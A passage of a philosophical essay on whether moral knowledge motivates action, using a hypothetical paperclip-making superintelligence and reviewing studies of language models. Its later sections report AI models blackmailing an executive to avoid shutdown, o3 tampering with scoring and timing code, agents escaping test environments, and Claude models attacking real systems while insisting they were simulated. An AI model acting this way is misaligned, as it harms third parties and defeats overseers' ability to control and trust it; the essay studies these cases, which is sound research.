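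Age at injury seems to matter. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. Unlike most people injured as adults, these two also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Two patients cannot establish much, but we would expect this contrast if children need certain emotions and motives to learn morality, and can keep what they have learned if they lose those motives later. That would support Railton's view that understanding and good motivation develop together, while allowing that the understanding can remain after the motivation is lost.

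### Ethics professors

The people who most resemble the treatise's author are ethics professors, whose job includes writing about what people ought to do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what the professors actually did.

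The groups' opinions differed most on the question about meat. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and just under 20% of the other professors. Their eating habits differed much less. According to Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009), 25.5% of the ethicists said they never ate such meat, compared with 19.4% of the other philosophers and 13.7% of the other professors. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal.

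So at least a third of the ethicists thought that regularly eating this meat was bad and still ate some. Not all of them were acting against their own judgement, because someone who eats bacon twice a year can consistently condemn eating it regularly. But the typical ethicist reported eating this kind of meat at about three meals a week. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust review all their studies and conclude that ethicists on average behave just like professors in other fields. In the one study that compared several kinds of behaviour with people's stated views, ethicists were also no more likely than other professors to live up to their own.

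Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey in German-speaking countries. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) reports that ethicists thought people should give an average of 6.9% of their salary to charity, compared with 4.6% for other philosophers and 5.1% for other professors. All three groups gave about 4.5%, so the ethicists fell furthest short of their own standard. Meat was the exception this time, since ethicists were more likely both to condemn eating it and to be vegetarians.

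These results do not refute internalism. An ethicist who argues for vegetarianism but eats meat may still feel slightly motivated to avoid it, which is all strong internalism requires. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who expects deeper understanding to improve conduct. A defender of that view can reply that all professors understand the basics, and that a specialist's knowledge of ethical theory is not the kind of understanding that improves people. Railton's argument, for example, was about what small children learn from living with others. But this reply also removes a reason for hope about the paperclip maker, because the treatise displays the kind of theoretical expertise that seems to make so little difference to how professors behave.

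### Weakness of will and listlessness

Everyone sometimes acts against their own judgement about what is best, which philosophers call weakness of will. For example, a man decides he should go to bed but watches another episode. Unlike most of the evidence about psychopaths, this case shows a failure to follow a norm of agency, because the man does not do what he has concluded he should do. Every theory can easily accommodate it. Internalists say that his judgement gave him some motivation to go to bed, but he was more motivated to keep watching. Externalists say that his desire to be rested was weaker than his desire to find out what happens next. Korsgaard can say that he is acting, but defectively.

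Weakness of will is a poor description of the paperclip maker. The man on the sofa usually regrets what he is doing and would welcome a device that switched the television off at eleven, whereas the paperclip maker would disable any device that switched off its furnace. If it never concludes that it should stop, all things considered, it is not failing to carry out its own decision.

Listlessness is much harder for strong internalists to explain. In a 1979 paper, Michael Stocker pointed out that tiredness, illness or despair can leave someone able to see the good she could do but with no desire to do it. Alfred Mele developed the idea in 1996 with the example of a woman who has helped her ailing uncle for years because she thinks she is morally required to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes clinically depressed. She still believes she ought to help her uncle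 but is no longer motivated to.

It would be strange to say that the depressed woman in Mele's hypothetical case has changed her mind about her uncle, or that she never really believed she should help him. A strong internalist could insist that she has a faint motivation to help, which the depression has overwhelmed. That may be true of many depressed people, but the internalist has to say that it must be true of all of them, and nothing we know about depression supports this. Though hypothetical, the case is better evidence against strong internalism than anything from the study of psychopaths, because we have much less reason to doubt what the woman believes.

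Conditional internalists can accept this case, since Smith already counts depression as a form of practical irrationality. Depression also tends to weaken a person's motivation for almost everything. The woman does not neglect her uncle to pursue another project energetically. To turn her into the paperclip maker, one would have to remove her concern for other people but leave her ambition and ability to plan intact.

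### What people say about someone who is unmoved

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can really judge an act to be wrong without being moved to avoid it, and some have surveyed non-philosophers on the question. Shaun Nichols (2002) described to students a psychopath who has hurt and killed people for money, and who says he knows that this is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether the man really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and a large majority said that he does. This suggests that the ordinary idea of moral understanding does not require motivation, as externalists maintain.

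Gunnar Björnsson and several colleagues tried to repeat Nichols's study and got quite different results. In *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions*, they also point out problems with its design and report new surveys meant to avoid them. People were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understands* that something is wrong than that he *believes* it is wrong. The answers suggest that most people have an internalist idea of moral belief.

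One can understand a claim without believing it, as an atheist may understand the doctrine of the Trinity. So people might say that the paperclip maker understands why it ought to stop but doesn't believe that it ought to. This is close to the strong internalist's position as Dung describes it.

Surveys like these can show how people use words such as "believe", but not what produces motivation. People might refuse to call an unmoved person's attitude a belief just because, in their experience, people who believe that something is wrong usually avoid it. The surveys also provide little evidence about conditional internalism, because most people have no settled view about who counts as fully rational.

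### From people to machines

Everyone in these studies has a human brain and was once a child who depended on adults. Human drives and reasoning evolved together, and each person's upbringing shaped them together. Even a psychopath usually wants money, company and freedom, and so has reason to consider what other people will tolerate. If these shared drives make amoralists rare, as Brink's view suggests, we cannot use the proportion of amoralists among clever humans to estimate the proportion among clever machines.

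Cases of brain injury and depression suggest that moral understanding can outlast moral motivation, but not that anyone could acquire the understanding without having had the motivation first. Similarly, some strokes leave people able to write but unable to read, even a sentence they have just written. It does not follow that a child could learn to write without ever learning to read.

A machine, however, might not have to learn morality as a child does. People have written a great deal about what they owe one another and why, and most of the writers cared about the answer. A machine could learn from this writing without needing anyone's affection or fearing anyone's anger. We cannot learn from studies of humans whether it would pick up the writers' concern along with their conclusions, because no human has ever learned morality that way.

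## Whether greater capability makes normative errors rarer

People make fewer mistakes in arithmetic as they get better at it, and a superintelligence would hardly ever get a sum wrong. A normative error is also a mistake, because the agent fails to do what a binding norm requires, so one might expect a superintelligence to make very few normative errors too.

### Why calculation errors become rarer

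Suppose the paperclip maker misplaces a decimal point and orders 1,000 tonnes of steel when it needs 10,000. It will make fewer paperclips, and paperclips are all it wants. It can find the mistake by repeating the sum or by noticing that it has run out of steel. Once it fixes the faulty procedure, it will make more paperclips from then on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that a machine that improves its own algorithms benefits for the rest of its existence, so he expects powerful systems to be strongly motivated to improve themselves.

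Melting down an occupied bridge is different because, unless someone punishes the machine, it gains paperclips by doing this and would lose them by stopping. It can check whether the act is wrong by rereading its own treatise, but it may have no motive to act on the answer.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Preparation can make some tasks easier to verify. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps with checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", though some correct answers won't be on it. Developers could likewise collect accepted answers to moral questions. Their list would settle whether a machine may melt down a bridge with people on it, but it would help little with the new cases in the treatise or with questions on which its compilers disagree.

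Bensinger similarly thought, in his essay about the genie, that it was easy to put a reasoning machine in a feedback loop with reality that rewards it for being smarter, but hard to build a loop that rewards it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. An engine fails if a machine designs it badly, but nothing comparable has to happen when the machine wrongly concludes that it may break a promise. Bensinger added that small gains in intelligence can build on one another, because a slightly better programmer can write a better one still, but that a half-good machine editing its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good.

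That last claim seems too pessimistic, because a half-good machine might want to become better and would then not edit itself at random. But it would need some way to tell which changes were improvements, and Bensinger thinks that feedback is hard to provide.

Even perfect feedback on ethical dilemmas might not be enough, because it would reward correct answers, which the paperclip maker would also give. Such training could greatly improve a machine's knowledge of what norms require without making it any more likely to be moved by them.

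### Three chances of going wrong

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Consider only decisions where a norm binds the agent.

- *k* is the chance that the agent recognises what the norm requires.
- *m* is the chance that, having recognised this, it is sufficiently moved to try to comply.
- *e* is the chance that, having tried, it succeeds.

If nothing else leads the agent to comply, the chance that it complies is *k* × *m* × *e*, and the chance of a violation is 1 − *kme*. The table uses invented numbers to compare three agents. The last four columns give violations per 1,000 decisions, rounded to the nearest whole number.

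| *k* | *m* | *e* | Not recognised | Not moved | Badly executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 200 | 80 | 72 | 352 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 102 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 | 500 | 0 | 501 |

The agent in the second row is much better at recognising and executing than the one in the first, and it commits less than a third as many violations. So the analogy with arithmetic is partly right, because many normative errors come from ignorance or incompetence, and greater capability should reduce those. But in almost all of the violations that remain, the agent knows what the norm requires and isn't sufficiently moved by it, compared with fewer than a quarter of the violations in the first row.

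The rate of violations cannot fall below 1 − *m*, however high *k* and *e* become. If *m* fell as the agent became more capable, the gains from higher *k* and *e* could disappear. With *k* and *e* at 0.999, the more capable agent violates norms more often than the original one if its *m* is below about 0.65. If *m* is zero, as externalists think it could be for the paperclip maker, *k* and *e* have no effect on the rate of violations.

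An agent with a lower rate of violations can still commit more of them in total. If the agent in the second row makes ten times as many decisions as the one in the first, it will commit about 1,018 violations in the time the other takes to commit 352. It may also have more power, so that each violation does more harm.

*k* does not have to rise either. A professional mathematician may make more mistakes than a schoolchild because she attempts much harder problems. Likewise, a superintelligence might be able to make a thousand copies of a person's mind, and would then have to work out what it owed to each copy. It could understand all our present obligations perfectly and still be wrong about new ones that exist only because of its abilities.

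### What each position predicts about being moved

The four positions on knowing and being moved can now be restated as claims about how *m* depends on capability.

Strong internalism implies very little about *m*, because the motivation it guarantees may be too weak to make an agent try to comply. Häggström's much stronger premise, that moral knowledge compels action, means that *m* reaches 1 at some level of capability. A conditional internalist could expect *m* to rise more gradually, but only if greater capability also makes an agent more rational in the demanding sense the condition requires.

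Constitutivists should give different answers for different norms. For the norm of taking the means to one's ends, *m* should be high from the beginning. For respect for persons, *m* could rise with insight, but only if respect follows from what every agent is trying to do.

For externalists, *m* depends on what the agent happens to want, which greater capability need not change. A very capable agent whose goal conflicts with a norm would also have reason to keep that goal, and would be good at keeping it.

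People who think that understanding and good motivation develop together expect *m* to usually rise with *k*. Railton expects more general AI to include agents that work without direct human supervision and that people can have social relations with, rather than merely use. Such agents might acquire norms and motives together, but a machine that learned its ethics from books might not.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest another way motivation might depend on intelligence. Like Bostrom's machine that adopts promise-keeping to win trust, a general AI might change its own goals to get better at cooperating, bargaining and resisting blackmail. The changes it chose would depend on how intelligent it was. In a highly competitive environment, AIs that started with different goals might end up with nearly the same ones.

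If that happened, the agents might all be moved to keep their promises, so *m* for that norm would rise. But changes that help an agent bargain can also make it more dangerous. Miller and his co-authors list threats and blackmail among the possible benefits. Omohundro describes an agent that makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveals this to others to deter them.

### When incoherence costs the agent

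Whether greater capability makes norm violations rarer depends most on who is harmed by them. An agent that is bad at choosing means to its ends usually bears the harm itself.

Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever being better off by her own standards. Other people can also exploit such preferences with what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the paperclip maker ranks the cities this way as places for its furnace, and would give 100 paperclips for each improvement. A haulier moves the furnace from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, taking 100 paperclips each time. The machine agreed to every move, but its furnace is back where it started and it has 300 fewer paperclips.

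Predictions can be incoherent in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50%, but the forecasts it expects to make after seeing tomorrow's data average 75%. A bookmaker can offer it a series of contracts that it considers fair at the time but together guarantee it a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that, under certain rules for betting, the bookmaker can extract at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the forecaster's wealth, where *D* measures the distance between the two sets of predictions. For a single yes-or-no question, *D* is the difference between the two probabilities. Here it is 0.25, so the forecaster can lose up to a fifth of its wealth.

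According to the same paper, this result concerns internal consistency and does not imply that either prediction is inaccurate. A forecaster who always gave a 75% chance of rain in the Sahara could be perfectly coherent, as could Gibbard's Caligula.

Omohundro expects self-improving machines to go further than evolution or markets in removing such weaknesses. Competitors push an agent to fix only the weaknesses they already exploit, whereas a machine that examines its own design can look for ones nobody has found yet. He thinks the machine will remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and that in the limit it will behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected utility.

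This limit is more controversial than the money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that standard theorems about expected utility, such as Savage's, show only when we can represent an agent's preferences as maximizing expected utility, not whether others can exploit an agent whose preferences don't fit that form. The paper also argues that money-pump arguments rely on a crucial assumption that is probably false, at least when they aim to show that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options.

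Exploitable preferences may also do little harm in practice. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give the board circular preferences like those in the three-cities example, even when each director's preferences are consistent. Many of these companies still do very well. So we should expect greater capability to remove the kinds of incoherence that do serious harm, but not necessarily every kind.

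None of this makes other people safer. In the same talk, Omohundro predicts that a powerful chess-playing machine would resist being turned off, break into other computers and try to steal resources. He says it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Self-improvement would make this machine better at stealing as well as at avoiding money pumps.

### When other people pay

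J. Storrs Hall is more optimistic in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. He thinks cheating is beneficial only in the short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. In humans, he says, criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ. An AI that cheated and expected to live forever would also always have to worry about being found out.

The evidence that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes does not transfer easily to machines. Intelligent people often have better ways to make a living than stealing. Official figures also include only the offenders whom the authorities identify, and a superintelligence would be unusually hard to catch.

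Hall also argues that AI would benefit from trading with us even if it were far more productive. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and he makes eight doohickeys. You give him 12 widgets for all his doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making these by yourself would have taken eight and a half hours, so you have saved half an hour. Joe would have needed 12 hours to make his widgets, so he has saved four.

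The example shows that trading with Joe is better for you than ignoring him, but not that it is better than robbing him. You would do better to evict Joe if putting a machine in his workshop saved you a full hour a day. Hall concedes that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. His concession largely undermines the argument as applied to a superintelligence, which by definition is far more capable than the people it deals with.

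Law is supposed to deter people from harming others. Kolt (2026) discusses how law would apply to AI agents that outperform humans in *Superintelligence and Law*, and distinguishes two reasons for obeying it. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought of laws as commands backed by the threat of punishment, and Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of his actions. H. L. A. Hart thought that this left out people who accept the law. They use its rules to judge their own and other people's conduct, and will obey even when nobody would punish them.

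The paperclip maker could easily be Holmes's bad man. Suppose it would gain a million paperclips by melting down a bridge, but a court that found out would confiscate ten million. If the chance of detection is 50%, the machine expects to lose five million, so it leaves the bridge alone. If it becomes clever enough to reduce that chance to 5%, it expects to lose only half a million, so melting down the bridge becomes worthwhile, even though its attitude to the people on the bridge has not changed.

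Kolt gives several reasons why sanctions might fail against superintelligent agents. A court could order someone to disable an agent, modify it or confiscate its assets, but the order might be impossible to carry out if the agent was more capable than the people enforcing it. The agent's motives might also be so unlike ours that the threat of sanctions would not deter it. Developers might be reluctant to build in the means of imposing sanctions, because using them could cost money. A superintelligent agent might also avoid obvious violations while committing others that humans cannot easily detect.

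Fear of sanctions can therefore hide a low *m*. Let *s* be the chance that an agent who recognises a norm but is not sufficiently moved by it tries to comply anyway, because it fears punishment or hopes to profit. The agent in the last row of the table has an *m* of 0.5. If *s* is 0.9, it commits about 52 violations per 1,000 decisions, fewer than either of the other two agents commits without sanctions. If it becomes powerful enough to reduce *s* to 0.1, it commits about 451. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how an agent would behave unsupervised.

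An agent might also reduce its recorded violations by changing the rules. Kolt expects AI agents to help write and enforce laws, including laws that apply to themselves. An agent that wanted to make more transactions online, for example, could draft more lenient rules for cryptocurrency. But it could not change norms that follow from what agency is, because those norms don't depend on legislation.

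An agent that accepted the law in Hart's sense would avoid many of these problems. It would comply even when nobody was watching, and it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt contrasts this with an AI imagined by Bruce Schneier, which knows all the world's financial information and regulations and aims to make as much profit as it legally can. Such an AI would probably find loopholes that no human would understand or even notice. But Kolt calls it "a tall order" to build agents that see themselves as bound by law. AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving what it was meant to measure, so they might learn to pass tests of whether they accept the law without actually accepting it.

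### Without human weaknesses

A better argument for expecting artificial agents to follow norms is that they may lack some of the weaknesses that make humans break them. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) say they think an AI without feelings could have what John Rawls called a sense of justice, which includes acting from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They object to strategic compliance because it ends when circumstances change. Acting from a principle requires a disposition to follow it even when breaking it would be in one's interests, and a machine could have that disposition without feeling anything.

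They add that moral weakness, self-deception and motivated reasoning threaten human commitments, and that developers could shape an AI to resist these pressures more reliably. A man who persuades himself that his lie is harmless has a problem with *k*, because he no longer recognises what honesty requires. A woman who knows she should own up but is too frightened to do it has a problem with *m*. An AI might have neither problem. Hall similarly suggests that an AI might lack the instinct to defer to authority, which led many people in Stanley Milgram's experiments to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks.

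This is a strong argument about an agent that is already committed to good norms. But human weaknesses also keep people from acting on bad commitments. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't do it. A soldier may resolve to carry out a massacre and then lose his nerve. Curing only their weakness of will would have made both of them behave worse. Likewise, if the paperclip maker is free from self-deception and weakness of will, it will act without hesitation while knowing exactly what it is doing to the people on the bridge.

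Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a sense of justice will emerge spontaneously in future systems, and they do not claim that greater capability would produce the right commitments. They think developers would most likely have to build in a sense of justice through deliberate choices about design and training. If they are right, *m* may well be higher in some machines than in any human, but this will depend on what developers aim for and how well they achieve it.

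They also think that we could test a machine's commitment in ways that we can't test a person's. For example, researchers could put the same system through many simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it kept to its principles when they worked against it. This would help distinguish acceptance from strategic compliance. But as they acknowledge, a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently, and a more capable system would presumably be better at recognising it.

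## What present AI models show

Researchers can ask a language model what a norm requires and then give it a chance to break that norm. They can also rerun the same situation hundreds of times with one fact changed, which they can't do with people. Most of these studies test human norms, such as the rules of a task, but a few test whether models take the means to the ends they are given.

### Choosing a worse means

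In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options whose payoffs she does not know. She can choose which to try next with a standard formula that gives extra credit to the options she has tried least. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test in which Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, had to write out this formula, calculate the value of each option, and act on the result. Its working was correct 89% of the time, but it often picked the best option it had already tried instead of the one for which it had calculated the highest value.

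*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) found a similar gap in how Qwen models treat testimony. A source told the models which options had paid off, and sometimes the source reported the opposite of every result. Even when a model correctly answered that the source was lying, it took the source's report at face value more than 80% of the time when a separate prompt asked which of two new options would pay. Because the prompts were separate, the model couldn't see its own verdict when it chose, and a person who had forgotten that she caught a liar would make the same mistake.

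Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find a key and a door in a small maze. They describe three failures in which the model walked into a wall although, when asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked. They also estimated the model's beliefs and preferences over 3,194 moves, and used these estimates to calculate how much value each move lost compared with the best available move. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from errors in the estimated preferences.

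These models fail at a norm of agency in a way that the paperclip maker does not. They are also fairly small, and their failures lower their scores on the task. Developers have strong reason to remove such errors, so we can learn little from these errors about a superintelligence.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They then made each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power when asked about health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it. Scores for the match between stated values and chosen actions ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match.

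GPT-4o-mini's choices contradicted its stated values in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. Its score of 0.564 makes it seem less consistent than this because the score is an F1, which excludes one kind of match, here probably the cases where a model both endorses a value and acts on it.

Reasoning before giving advice can make a model follow its stated values less closely. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten values they would encourage in people facing various dilemmas. Each model then advised those people, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. On 500 dilemmas, three of the models gave advice that matched their stated values less well when they reasoned first. GPT-4o's score, for instance, fell from 0.453 to 0.415. Gemini-3-Flash was the exception, rising from 0.477 to 0.498. Random answers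 would score about 0.3.

A model can score low without having betrayed its values, because the scoring treats silence about a value as neutrality towards it. Someone who cares about tradition can still advise a friend about her noisy flatmate without mentioning tradition. The models also had nothing to gain by abandoning their values. These studies are good evidence that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to its advice, but weak evidence about whether a norm can move a model when it has some reason to act otherwise.

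### Naming a norm and then breaking it

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers a reason to do something wrong. In one fictional scenario, a model that handles a company's e-mail learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed him anyway. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

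These models, which look like amoralists, may have been writing fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as human writers tend to, with an AI that misbehaves. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the models may have written "this is unethical" as a character's line. However, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

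METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cases that do not depend on a story. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave programming tasks to OpenAI's model o3. Asked to write a fast program, o3 instead wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after METR told it not to. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

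Cheating was rare overall. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, where o3 could see the scoring code. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one case of a person cheating as the models did.

This is the closest real counterpart to Bensinger's genie, because o3 could describe what the user wanted but did something else. It does not refute motivational internalism, because METR asked o3 what the user intended, not what o3 ought to do. Even if o3 had said that it ought not to cheat, an internalist could doubt that the judgement was sincere.

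Newer models have done similar things. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes METR's later tests of models that companies used internally. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code that erased the evidence. An Anthropic model exploited a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Anthropic has also published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

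### Belief and motivation in the security incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's instructions were to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The instructions also stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, it wrote that it was in a simulation.

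If Mythos 5 believed this, its mistake resembled that of Williams's man who thinks the petrol is gin. But the model could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

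The model's stated beliefs also changed in a way that suited its plan. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

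A false belief does not fully explain the upload either. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan, and added signs that the network was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the network might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

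Mythos 5 had some disposition to avoid attacking real systems, but it acted on that disposition only when the facts left no doubt that the systems were real. This is a failure of motivation as well as belief, because an agent that cares about not attacking real systems would also stop when it thought a system might be real.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, to about 67%, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to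 zero. The model did respond to a lack of permission, but it raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

In the third incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Researchers also asked the model whether it would continue if it was certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

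The failures of belief and motivation seem to have reinforced each other. The drive to finish the task made the models worse at recognising what they were doing. In the earlier model of three chances, whatever lowered *m* also lowered *k*. An agent as indifferent as the paperclip maker would not need to persuade itself that there were no real victims, so it is hard to see why Mythos 5 kept insisting on this if it was completely indifferent to them. Perhaps it had some weak concern for them, or perhaps training had only taught it to write reasoning that sounds acceptable.

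Another explanation, which doesn't involve wishful thinking, is that the model may simply have tended to continue what it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the machines named in the task were fair targets. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic also found weak evidence that it had doubts it did not write down, but the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

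### Larger models and longer tasks

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how the errors of AI models change with model size and task length. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which differs between attempts. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its incoherence. On all the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger and more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

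These results do not necessarily count against Omohundro's expectation that powerful machines would remove their incoherence. Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error falls. If a larger model reduces its bias from 8 units to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although its total error falls from 10 units to 2. Omohundro also had a different kind of incoherence in mind, such as circular preferences. A machine with circular preferences among three cities could make the same foolish choices every time, and so have no variance.

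The results bear on what kind of failure to expect. A paperclip maker would show strong bias and little variance, because it would steadily pursue the wrong goal. A model that fails differently on each attempt is less like that, though it may still do serious damage. But the measure does not show whether inconsistent errors come from poor understanding or unsteady motivation.

Anthropic's simulations of the security incidents show no simple relationship between capability and restraint. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of one exercise, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. In software tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable model it compared, never tried. The absolute rates may be too high, because the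 automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. All the models that did serious harm had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

### What training changes

Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause, but it thinks one training decision probably contributed. It trained one version of the model with exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for giving up appropriately, and another version without them. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from partway through training and trained it on a wider range of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

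An externalist would expect this result, since both versions came from the same partly trained model and their behaviour differed according to what developers then rewarded. The result does not refute constitutivism, because a constitutivist can say that training made one version better at something every agent is trying to do, but nothing in the experiment requires that explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of reducing blackmail and similar misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, brought the rate close to zero.

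So practice at advising other people improved the model's own conduct, whereas a career in ethics seems to make little difference to professors' behavior. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that understanding and good motivation develop together. However, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%. The model learned the reasons from examples that always ended in the approved advice, so the experiment cannot show that the reasons alone would have changed its conduct.

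Training on the constitution also affected conduct. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, which is the same worry as the one about the machine that wrote the treatise.

Training on situations like the test carried over to other situations much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so it seems to have learned little more than how to pass the test.

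Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested how far an ethical outlook spreads from narrow training. They wrote four short constitutions for a small open model, Mistral 7B. One was Kantian and told the model to follow rules that everyone could adopt and never to treat persons merely as instruments. The other three were based on consequentialism, the virtues, and subordination to human authority. They then trained versions of the model on only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment. With all four constitutions, the model became safer on other kinds of request too. It also tended to endorse its own constitution's ethical beliefs, including some that the training examples didn't cover.

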